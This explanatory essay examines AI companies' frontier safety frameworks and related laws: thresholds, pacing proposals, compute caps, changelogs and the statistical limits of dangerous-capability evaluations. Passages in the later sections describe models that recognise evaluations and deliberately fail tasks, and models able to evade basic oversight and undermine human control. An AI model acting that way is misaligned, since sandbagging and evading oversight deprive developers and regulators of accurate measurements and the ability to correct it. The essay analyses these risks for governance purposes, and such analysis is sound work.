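Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of the voluntary frameworks into legal duties. So far, these laws mostly require companies to publish a plan and follow it, rather than requiring a particular response, such as withholding a model that has reached a stated threshold.

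| Law | Must a company publish a plan and follow it? | Must it respond to a result in a particular way? | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Yes, if it signs the code | Partly: it may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

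SB 53 places its main duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it applies safeguards based on its assessments. The company chooses both the thresholds and the safeguards.

A legal duty to follow a published plan makes a specific promise riskier to publish than a vague one, unless a regulator also sets a minimum for what the plan must contain. Suppose one company promises not to release a model that passes its weapons threshold until a red team has tried for two weeks to get past the filters and failed, while another promises only to inform its board. Both frameworks can be lawful, but the first company breaks the law if it releases its model after one week, while the second can release the same model the day after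 telling its board.

The law partly meets Habryka's objection. California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its published framework, and a company may not make materially false statements about whether it is following the framework. But a company can still rewrite its framework, even to loosen a promise before an unwelcome result arrives. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

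A company's legally enforceable commitments may not be its best-known ones. Anthropic, for example, keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the documents it uses to comply with laws such as SB 53. This lets it define catastrophic risk in the policy without adopting the legal definition, but outsiders have to read both the policy and the compliance documents to learn which commitments the state can enforce.

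New York came closer to requiring a particular response. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the condition that it be amended to remove the ban and bring the text close to that of California's law. Companies will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but will decide for themselves how to respond to a dangerous test result.

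The EU goes furthest in fixing responses by law. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a company can sign the code of practice to show how it complies. Under the code's safety chapter, the company defines risk levels and criteria for accepting risk, with a safety margin. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must first take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market.

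A signatory therefore has to hold back a model if it judges the risk unacceptable, but it makes that judgment itself, using criteria it wrote. The European Commission's AI Office can question both the criteria and the judgment, and the Commission has had the power to fine companies since August 2026. A company that refuses to sign must show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements.

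A $1 million fine would not influence a company in the game if a hold costs it $500 million, the figure used earlier for a delayed release. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a European fine of up to €1.2 billion. That might change its decision, but only if the Commission can show that the company misjudged the risk or ignored its own criteria.

### Proposals for shared thresholds

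Pressure for common rules grew during 2026. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, published in late July, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Lifland and colleagues use "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a given capability level are built. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might meet the company's Critical threshold for hacking.

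On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind, and say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost".

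One proposal is to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gives the right word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model is then about as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

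In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that companies should compare their models this way because most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. Pachocki published OpenAI's internal measurements as a first step, although they let competitors see how its models compare with theirs.

A single number such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would make a shared threshold easier to state and audit. For the results to be comparable, companies would have to use the same text, which none of them had trained on, and adjust for differences in how their models divide text into pieces. Even then, perplexity would not show whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. Further training and better tools can add dangerous abilities without changing perplexity much. Developers could use perplexity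 to decide when to run more demanding tests, but it couldn't replace those tests.

OpenAI's post also leaves out most of what a binding agreement would need. As Constantin notes, it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI suggests only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, because a duty to demonstrate safeguards would constrain companies if someone independent judged the demonstration. Without an independent judge, each company can set the limit to match the safeguards it already has.

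The same day, Amodei outlined federal legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing of the frontier. He says a White House accord has already encouraged other companies to take steps similar to Anthropic's on embedded evaluators.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the provisions that come closest to a fixed response. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or outside testers they license would also examine the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

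The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of later ones. An agency could extend the period substantially. Nobody would have to show that the model was dangerous, because the wait would depend only on its capability, but someone would still have to decide what counts as significantly more capable. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version voluntarily.

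Amodei wants federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. They also think liability is not enough without regulation, which Mowshowitz attributes to misaligned incentives.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory official testing of the most advanced models before release, and for limits on autonomous AI research that tighten as capability and risk increase. It also asks legislators to create powers in advance to deal with capabilities that nobody has yet identified as dangerous. Governments could first demand information, tests or extra safeguards, and later restrict access to computing power or take stronger public control.

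This resembles a default response with graduated steps, except that a public authority would choose the step. Microsoft would fix the range of responses before a surprising result and leave the choice until afterwards. A company could not predict the response to a given result from the law alone, but it would know that it could not make the final decision itself.

### Limits that do not depend on a test result

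The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published Westover's critique, thinks such proposals are a step forward but rely too much on judging whether each model is safe. Lifland supports Amodei's plans for risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and agrees that governments should be able to block models. He expects those decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is immature, but still prefers this approach to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

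He is less satisfied with the length of the waiting period. His group modelled a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to an AI model. It estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Anthropic has also undertaken to postpone one large training run for six weeks while other research continues, which the group estimates would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The group stresses that its estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain. Still, the results suggest that a pause can last for weeks and achieve little if a company stops the wrong activity.

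In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. In an illustrative disclosure, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for this research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year, a delay they think is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over.

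A cap of this kind needs no threshold for danger. It applies whether a test result is clear, inconclusive or wrong, so a company has nothing to gain from a favorable score. Auditors would measure chip use, which is easier to verify than whether a model is safe, though they would have to decide which research counts as improving capabilities. But a cap would restrict harmless work as much as dangerous work, and a company could still build something dangerous within the limit. A cap could slow development while developers and governments worked out how to respond to test results, but they would still have to decide what to do about a particular model.

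Westover adds that legislators would struggle to write down what a convincing safety argument must contain. Regulators might then treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. A rule based on a simple quantity such as computing power leaves less room for favoritism.

The group also disagrees with Amodei about countries the law would not cover. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland thinks that reducing the danger enough will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, to show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China still insisted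 on racing, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

That is a conditional pledge between countries in which one side moves first. Whether it works depends on whether China's leaders would rather both countries paused or both carried on. If they would rather both carried on, then judging by the game, the American offer would fail, although the pause would show this more clearly than a paper offer.

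### Rules that are slow to change

Law moves slowly, which is a disadvantage in a field that changes this fast. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, about one every four months. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but it takes effect in January 2027, more than eighteen months later. Between those dates, Anthropic rewrote its policy and amended the new version four times. If lawmakers had written Anthropic's 2023 trigger for autonomous replication into a statute, companies might still have to apply costly safeguards to models that Anthropic soon decided did not need them.

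Lawmakers may also set a threshold that looks strict when they write it but turns out to be too high, and companies will then cite their compliance as evidence that they have done enough. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed, and legislators are unlikely to know more.

But being slow to change also makes a law more binding than a company's policy. In the game, A's pledge failed when A could rewrite it in the week B paused. A legislature would need months to rewrite a law, and would have to do it in public, with people other than A's shareholders taking part. It is sensible for a statute to set the parts that should not change, such as who bears the burden of proof, what happens while a result is in dispute and who can stop a release. An agency can then revise the tests and thresholds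 more often. California has made a small start by having its technology department recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, though only the legislature can adopt them.

An agency with wide discretion can be lobbied or make mistakes, and companies will want to know in advance how it will use its powers. Anthropic favours outside bodies that decide which developers must argue for their models' safety and whether the arguments are good enough. It also favours countries harmonising their standards so that they don't compete to be the most lenient. It suggests that, until governments set up such bodies, standards organisations and auditors could do some of the work under voluntary arrangements.

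In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) warns that nobody has worked out how to run a deliberate slowdown. He expects governments to attempt one soon, perhaps after another incident frightens the public, and thinks that if nobody has prepared a good mechanism, policymakers will adopt a flawed one. Once that flawed mechanism is law, companies and regulators may have to work under it for years.

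## Can the possible results be listed in advance?

Suppose a developer tests each new model in four risk areas, such as biological weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research, and assigns it one of four levels in each. The levels can occur in any combination, so there are 4⁴, or 256, joint results. Adding an "inconclusive" level in every area raises the number to 5⁴, or 625. The right response also depends on whether the company's safeguards are ready, partly ready or missing, so a table with a response for every case needs 1,875 rows (625 × 3). If safeguards can be ready in one area and missing in another, each area has 15 possible states (5 × 3) and the table needs 15⁴, or 50,625, rows, which is too many for any company to write with care.

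### One rule for each area and level

Companies can instead write separate rules for each area and carry out the strictest response required in any area. Four areas at four levels then need only 16 rules, or 20 with the inconclusive level. If the biology rule requires withholding the model and the hacking rule requires only closer monitoring, the company withholds the model. Some responses, such as protecting the weights and informing a government, can't be ranked by strictness, but the company can carry out both.

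A company that takes this shortcut can miss a danger that comes from several moderate abilities together. Suppose an attack on a hospital's network requires someone to break into a server and deceive an employee, and a novice working alone succeeds at each step 1 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 0.01 percent of the time. A model that raises the chance of each step to 10 percent raises the chance of the whole attack to 1 percent, a hundredfold increase. If the company's threshold in each area is a twentyfold improvement, the model's tenfold improvement is below both thresholds and the rules allow its release.

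The company could add rules for combinations. Four areas form six pairs, so a rule for "moderate in both" takes only six more lines. Rules for every combination of levels within each pair would take 96 lines (6 × 16) and still leave out attacks that draw on three abilities.

No rule covers a danger in a fifth area, however finely the company divides the other four. A default response would apply, but only once somebody notices the danger, and companies promise very little about looking for such dangers.

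### How exact the published frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades all twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them and who oversees the work. Each criterion has a scale from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

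Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI at 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8. The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately set the benchmark above current industry practice. They graded only what the frameworks promise, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. They graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. G42, an Emirati company, came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write.

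Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on commitments to look for unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. In an earlier version of its framework, OpenAI set up a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk and described its own list as "almost certainly not exhaustive", but it later dropped that commitment. Meta's framework allows new risk areas to be added, but the process starts only once a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, when the danger is already well advanced.

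No company scored above 50 percent for committing to halt development when its safeguards fall short. Four reached that mark, each with a weakness:

- OpenAI promised to halt development at its Critical level but did not cover withdrawing a model already in use.
- Anthropic promised to pause training but used weaker language about models in use.
- Meta promised to stop, but only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's equally dangerous model could release Meta from the promise.
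- xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

The other eight scored 25 percent or less. METR counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, but it recorded whether such conditions were present, while SaferAI graded how firm they were. METR's eight did not include xAI, which was among SaferAI's top four. Two organisations that review these documents professionally disagreed about whether xAI's framework contains the commitment, which suggests that its wording would not settle a dispute with the company either.

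Companies are clearer about how they will decide. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent for defining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. A reader can therefore often learn which steps come before a decision without being able to predict its outcome.

Bengio and colleagues set the same twelve frameworks side by side. Six of them, as they stood in 2025, show how much the lists vary:

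| Developer | Risk areas | Levels | Response at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | High, Critical | Halt development until safeguards meet the Critical standard |
| Meta | 2 | Moderate, High, Critical | Stop development |
| Microsoft | 3 | Low, Medium, High, Critical | Further review and safeguards |
| Amazon | 3 | One threshold | No public release without appropriate safeguards |
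| Naver | 2 | Low risk, risk identified, high risk | Do not deploy |
| G42 | 3 | 1 to 4 | Maximum safety and security measures |

These companies use the shortcut. Counting "below High" as a third level, OpenAI's three areas have 27 joint results, but nine rules cover them all. Microsoft's areas have 64, and twelve rules cover them. The length of the list therefore doesn't stop companies from writing one. Some responses in the table are exact, such as "stop development", but others, such as "further review", would fit almost anything the company did next.

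Companies also disagree about which dangers to list, so a model could cause a harm that its developer left out. METR found that the most common are biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research. Magic adds models that copy themselves across servers and earn money to keep running, NVIDIA adds unlawful discrimination, and Cohere lists malware and the sexual exploitation of children. Bengio and colleagues point out that some known harms, including unlawful surveillance and intimate images made without consent, get less attention in the frameworks.

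Most of the levels are described in words, not numbers. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, but SaferAI gave eight companies 10 percent or less for putting numbers on them. No company set a measurable pass mark for its safeguards against misuse, such as letting fewer than 1 percent of jailbreak attempts succeed. OpenAI gives a number for one threshold. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

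SaferAI also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent overall, three times the median, so most companies could be much more specific by borrowing from one another. The same company would score only 39 percent on risk analysis, the group of criteria that includes thresholds. The researchers suggest that oversight lags because companies have not adopted existing methods, while good methods for analysing these risks may not exist yet. If they are right, companies deserve more blame for not naming who can stop a release than for not naming the score that should stop it.

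### A plan with numbers in it

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the leaders, sets out a more exact plan. The company fills in a maximum score for each public test of general knowledge, mathematics, programming, biology and hacking. A model that reaches any of these scores triggers a stricter stage, with full evaluations every six months or whenever effective compute has grown fourfold. If the company then cannot rule out a dangerous capability, it must put the matching safeguards in place or halt. It must also halt if it cannot confirm, within four weeks of starting the full evaluation, that its security is good enough for the model.

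An outsider could check nearly all of this from dates and scores. But METR gives reference scores from 2024 to help companies fill in the blanks, and these show how quickly the numbers can go out of date. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview, released four months later, scored 73.1 percent. A developer that had set its limit at 65 percent would have gone from 7.6 points below it to 8.1 points above it between those two releases.

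The limit is still useful, because crossing it only starts the harder tests. Those tests are not exactly specified, since METR leaves the definitions of the truly dangerous capabilities blank in the template. METR also warns that this stage may not be adequate for companies building the most advanced models.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google, the parent company of Google DeepMind, published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. The framework covers four areas: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, and AI research combined with misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend). It defines five "critical capability levels" for severe harm across these areas. The new version adds two "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. One applies to models that understand their situation and can evade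 basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that they could seriously undermine human control.

If reaching a higher level in an area always means having reached the lower ones, these seven levels allow 48 joint results (3 × 2 × 2 × 4), few enough to list. Google also partly addresses the problem of combined abilities by putting stealth and AI research in the same area, because a model capable of both could interfere with how people build and check later models.

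Some responses are more exact than others. To protect the weights from theft, Google recommends a security level on RAND's scale for each critical level. For the three kinds of misuse, it recommends level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. It recommends level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI progress, and level 4 for one that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost. But Google may accept weaker security if it judges this adequate, for example because other companies protect similar models no better, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

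For misuse, Google commits to a process. It develops safeguards, tests them, estimates the remaining risk and, at a critical level, writes a safety case. An internal body must then find the risk acceptable before an outside release. Google says it cannot always anticipate which measures will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them only when a model reaches a given level. Google draws up what it calls a "response plan" after a model has set off an early warning, and the plan may consist of moving the warning threshold.

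The framework's firmest rule is that if a model reaches none of the seven levels, Google will treat its risk as acceptable for further development and release. In effect, the default response is to go ahead. A model with a dangerous ability outside the four areas would pass under this framework, although Google's other safety practices might catch it. Google says it continues to look for new risk areas and will update its approach as appropriate, but it does not commit to a method or a date.

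The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement overall, especially the tracked levels and the stronger security standard. It finds the governance section thin. That section is a single paragraph and does not name the body that approves releases. The analysis also objects that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

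In September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. The decision may have been right, but nobody could have used Google's framework to predict it from the model's scores. The framework only lists the scale of a release among the things Google may consider, and doesn't specify which results call for a restricted release.

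### What Anthropic dropped and rewrote

Anthropic's first policy came closer to a list than Google's does, and the company has recorded its reasons for changing it. Its changelog therefore offers the best evidence on how long specified tests and controls last. Apart from a narrowing of the security standard in May 2025, these are the changes that bear most on the question:

| Date | Change | Reason given |
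|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | An argument that the model is far enough below a threshold replaces tests named in advance | The best tests change often, and fixed ones may miss new risks or be too strict |
| October 2024 | General standards replace two figures: 1 percent of computing power for elicitation, and a sixfold safety margin between tests | Specific methods go out of date, and nobody can yet calculate the right margin |
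| October 2024 | Full testing at least every six months instead of every three | Teams were rushing tests instead of improving them |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next safety level's tests before building models at the current level | Capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels |
| February 2026 | No more lists of specific controls for future capabilities | Such lists proved "overly rigid" |
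| April 2026 | The threshold for automated research refers to a doubling of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| July 2026 | Constant or slowing progress does not meet that threshold, even if AI is contributing a great deal | The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement |

In 2024 Anthropic also published a list of times it had not followed its first policy to the letter. It had completed one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and a better way to track its own compliance.

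The late tests support the case for flexibility, since the three-day delay improved the results without affecting anyone's safety. The missing elicitation methods are more serious, because a test without them can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic found this problem by comparing its work with a written requirement. With a looser requirement, it would have recorded fewer shortfalls and missed some that were worth knowing about.

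### Learning or loosening

The changelog can be read as evidence that nobody can list results in advance in a field that moves this fast. Anthropic says it still cannot do so in much detail. It had more practice at writing such lists than anyone else, so its failure to keep them up to date is some evidence for this reading. Anthropic also kept adding dangers to its policy while it removed tests, including a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and one for helping state weapons programs in March 2025. A company that only wanted fewer obligations would have had little reason to add these.

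Google DeepMind also revised its description of the threshold that Anthropic reworded twice, which suggests that the capability is hard to define. Its February 2025 framework gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example of a substantial acceleration in AI progress. The September 2025 version removed the figure and the dates and referred only to "historical rates".

The changes could also mean that developers loosened whatever had become inconvenient. Most of the changes in Anthropic's table gave the company more freedom. Both rewordings of the research threshold made it harder to reach. Researchers can become twice as productive without progress doubling, and progress can slow down while still being much faster than it would have been without AI. The first change in the table made the policy less specific, but it also required Anthropic to argue that a model was safe, where a fixed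 test might have let the model pass.

Zhu found that a large majority of the changes weakened commitments, but this alone doesn't show whether the companies were learning honestly. The people who designed these policies wanted the first thresholds to err on the early side, and a company that learns more about a deliberately cautious guess will usually relax it. The weakening would look suspicious if companies had begun with random guesses, because honest learning should then have tightened about as many commitments as it loosened.

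The timing of a change and the explanation for it are more informative. SaferAI notes that xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework in August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. This timing is what one would expect if xAI wanted to avoid an inconvenient limit, but it doesn't prove that motive. Google DeepMind (2025) said that the September version of its framework "sharpened" the definitions of its critical levels, but SaferAI found them less precise. A definition for biological weapons no longer mentioned self-replicating agents, and one general threshold for hacking had replaced two that included numbers. SaferAI found no clear justification for these changes, and without one, outsiders can't tell whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment. Anthropic did better on this point because it published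 its reasons at length.

A company that drops a commitment because a test is out of date can name a better test to replace it. If its board cannot practically approve each new test, the company has good reason to let someone else approve them, but not to stop naming them before the results are in. METR's template keeps the scores in a separate public document, which the company updates as tests improve, recording and justifying every change. Anthropic could have done the same. It could also have kept the 1 percent figure for elicitation as a minimum and added a duty to do more where a realistic attacker would.

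The record therefore partly supports the first reading, but mainly for tests and controls meant for capabilities that no model has yet. Descriptions of the dangers have lasted much better. In May 2025, Anthropic's lower weapons threshold concerned models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use such weapons. The same words appear in Anthropic's July 2026 policy, although they now apply only to chemical and biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic has also kept its weapons filters as the response to that capability. A developer can evidently describe a familiar danger and a response to it, and expect both to last for a year or more, as long as it can replace the test that determines when the response is needed.

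The EU's code of practice requires some planning for dangers further off. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels for each serious risk they identify, including at least one level that their model has not reached. This resembles the promise that Anthropic dropped in March 2025, but a company has to plan only one level ahead. Companies will often guess that level wrongly and have to correct it.

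Each correction gives a company an opportunity to loosen the rule. But a definition precise enough to need correcting also gives outsiders something to test, as Cotra showed with the research threshold that Anthropic has reworded twice. To test Google's threshold, an outsider would first have to get the company to agree on what "substantially accelerating from historical rates" means.

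## Are results clear enough to trigger a response?

A developer can define a threshold exactly and still be unable to tell whether a model has reached it. Part of this uncertainty is statistical, and adding tasks to the test reduces it. But people may also doubt whether the test measures the danger at all, and adding tasks doesn't address that doubt.

### How far off a score can be

Suppose a company will withhold any model that can pass at least 50 percent of hacking tasks of a certain kind. It gives a new model 30 of them, and the model passes 13 and gets half credit for one more, for a score of 45 percent. The model might have scored higher or lower on another 30 tasks of the same kind. The standard error, an estimate of this variation, is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 30), or about 9 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 27 to 63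 percent. If the company repeated the test many times with new tasks, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the model's true pass rate over all possible tasks of that kind. The model's true pass rate could therefore be far below the threshold or well above it.

With 300 tasks and the same score of 45 percent, the interval runs from 39.4 to 50.6 percent, which still just includes the 50 percent threshold. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so using ten times as many tasks makes it only about three times narrower. For the interval to exclude the threshold, the company would need 381 tasks if the score were 45 percent and about 9,600 if it were 49 percent.

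These figures assume that results on different tasks are independent. If the 300 tasks form 30 groups of ten similar tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between results within each group, they provide about as much information as 55 independent tasks. The interval then runs from about 32 to 58 percent.

A plan with rows only for "above" and "below" would count the 45 percent as below and release the model. On a 30-task test, a model with a true pass rate of 55 percent, which the plan is meant to stop, would score under 50 percent and be released about 23 percent of the time. The plan needs a third row for scores whose interval includes the threshold. With 30 tasks, that row covers 10 to 20 passes. With 300, it covers 134 to 166, which is a much smaller share of the possible scores. The plan should therefore also fix the number of tasks, so that the company can't decide afterward how much evidence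 is enough.

### What more tasks cannot fix

Weak elicitation lowers the whole confidence interval. Suppose a model could pass 60 percent of the tasks with good tools but passes only 45 percent with the evaluators' tools. With 3,000 tasks, the interval would run from about 43 to 47 percent, and the company would be more confident than before in an estimate that is 15 points too low. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have found everything a model can do. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task might also learn what it lacks from instructions and examples given during use.

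A model that recognises a test can do badly on purpose. If a model with a true pass rate of 55 percent recognises a fifth of the tasks as tests and deliberately fails those, it will score about 44 percent however many tasks there are. Evaluators can try to prevent this by training the model on examples of the ability they are looking for. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this cannot work for an ability nobody has examples of, such as finding a kind of security flaw that no human has discovered. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic lists limitations of its argument, including the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

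The tasks may also be a poor guide to real harm. A model that correctly answers 60 percent of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but an attacker works on other problems and may find an approach that the evaluators never tried. More realistic tests reduce this doubt, but they take longer and usually have fewer participants or tasks, which widens the statistical interval again.

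Nobody can calculate a 95 percent interval for such doubts. A plan can still specify when they make a result inconclusive, for instance if the evaluators put less than a set amount of effort into elicitation, or if the logs show the model reasoning about whether it is being tested.

### Acting without proof in 2025

Several developers faced inconclusive results in 2025, and most of the prominent cases concerned biology. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its Level 3 safeguards, then called the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the lower of its weapons thresholds, but it could not rule this out, although it had done so for every earlier model. In that situation, its policy required Anthropic to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

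One of Anthropic's trials shows why the evidence was hard to interpret. Participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored them. People with only the internet averaged 25 percent, while people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, about two and a half times as much. The scores show a large difference in the quality of written plans, but not how many more people could carry one out. People using the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent, and Anthropic released that model without the Level 3 safeguards. The "cannot rule out" rule therefore still led to different safeguards for two models released on the same day.

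OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run software for a user. It treated the model as having High capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It took the same precaution in August with the reasoning version of GPT-5.

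Google reported during 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the early-warning alert for hacking ability but had not reached the critical capability level. Google thought a revision might reach that level within a few months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. In August it announced that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early-warning alert for weapons of mass destruction.

An alert calls for preparation, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI put safeguards in place as if the capability were present. Preparation is enough only if the warning comes early enough to act on, and Barnett and Thiergart see no guarantee that it will. The early sign and the dangerous ability could appear together, for example when a better prompting method improves both, or the dangerous ability could appear between two scheduled tests.

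All five of these models reached the public or paying customers. The companies' precautions were mostly filters, monitoring and security, which they had largely prepared in advance. These cases are good evidence that a developer will take moderately burdensome precautions in response to an inconclusive result, but they provide little evidence about whether it would accept a long delay.

### The grey zone

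Karnofsky uses the term "grey zone" for cases where a developer can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. When he and METR designed the first policies in 2023, they imagined something closer to a line, which a model would cross early enough for the developer to avoid imposing serious risk but with evidence clear enough to persuade governments to act. In his February 2026 defense of Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, he says they were mistaken. More than nine months after activating its Level 3 safeguards, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk those safeguards addressed was high.

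Karnofsky expects later thresholds to have grey zones too, and thinks they could be vast. A company that stopped work inside one would be asking others to take seriously a danger it could not demonstrate. He thinks governments and rivals would probably treat this as crying wolf, which could make a later, better-founded warning less effective. An escape clause has the same weakness, since a company that invoked it would have to announce a danger it could not prove.

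In that post, Karnofsky mentioned a well-resourced randomized trial whose results were still to come. He did not name it, but the laboratory trial with 153 participants that CSIS discusses fits the description. The researchers gave novices tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic material. Of the 77 people who could use AI models, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet.

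There were too few successes to conclude much. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, and a standard calculation puts the 95 percent interval for that ratio at roughly 0.2 to 2.8, so the models might have badly hindered people or almost tripled their chances. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. For example, 69 percent of people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

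A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6 to 12 percent would need about 360 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part. It would also have to finish quickly. The actual trial ran in the summer of 2025, and by the time its results appeared in February 2026, the leading developers had released stronger models. The trial left the risk from the models it tested in the grey zone, and developers can apply its results to newer models only by guessing how much more capable they are.

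On this evidence, Karnofsky is right that a threshold may produce no moment when everyone sees the danger. But his grey zone is wide partly because he wants evidence strong enough to move governments. A company can decide what to do with its own model without first persuading a sceptical legislature. Anthropic added its safeguards in May 2025 while its results were still in the grey zone, and the lack of proof did not make that decision a mistake. Karnofsky's argument is stronger against a long pause by one company, because the benefit he has in mind from such a pause depends largely on how others respond.

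### A threshold of 2 and an estimate of 1.97

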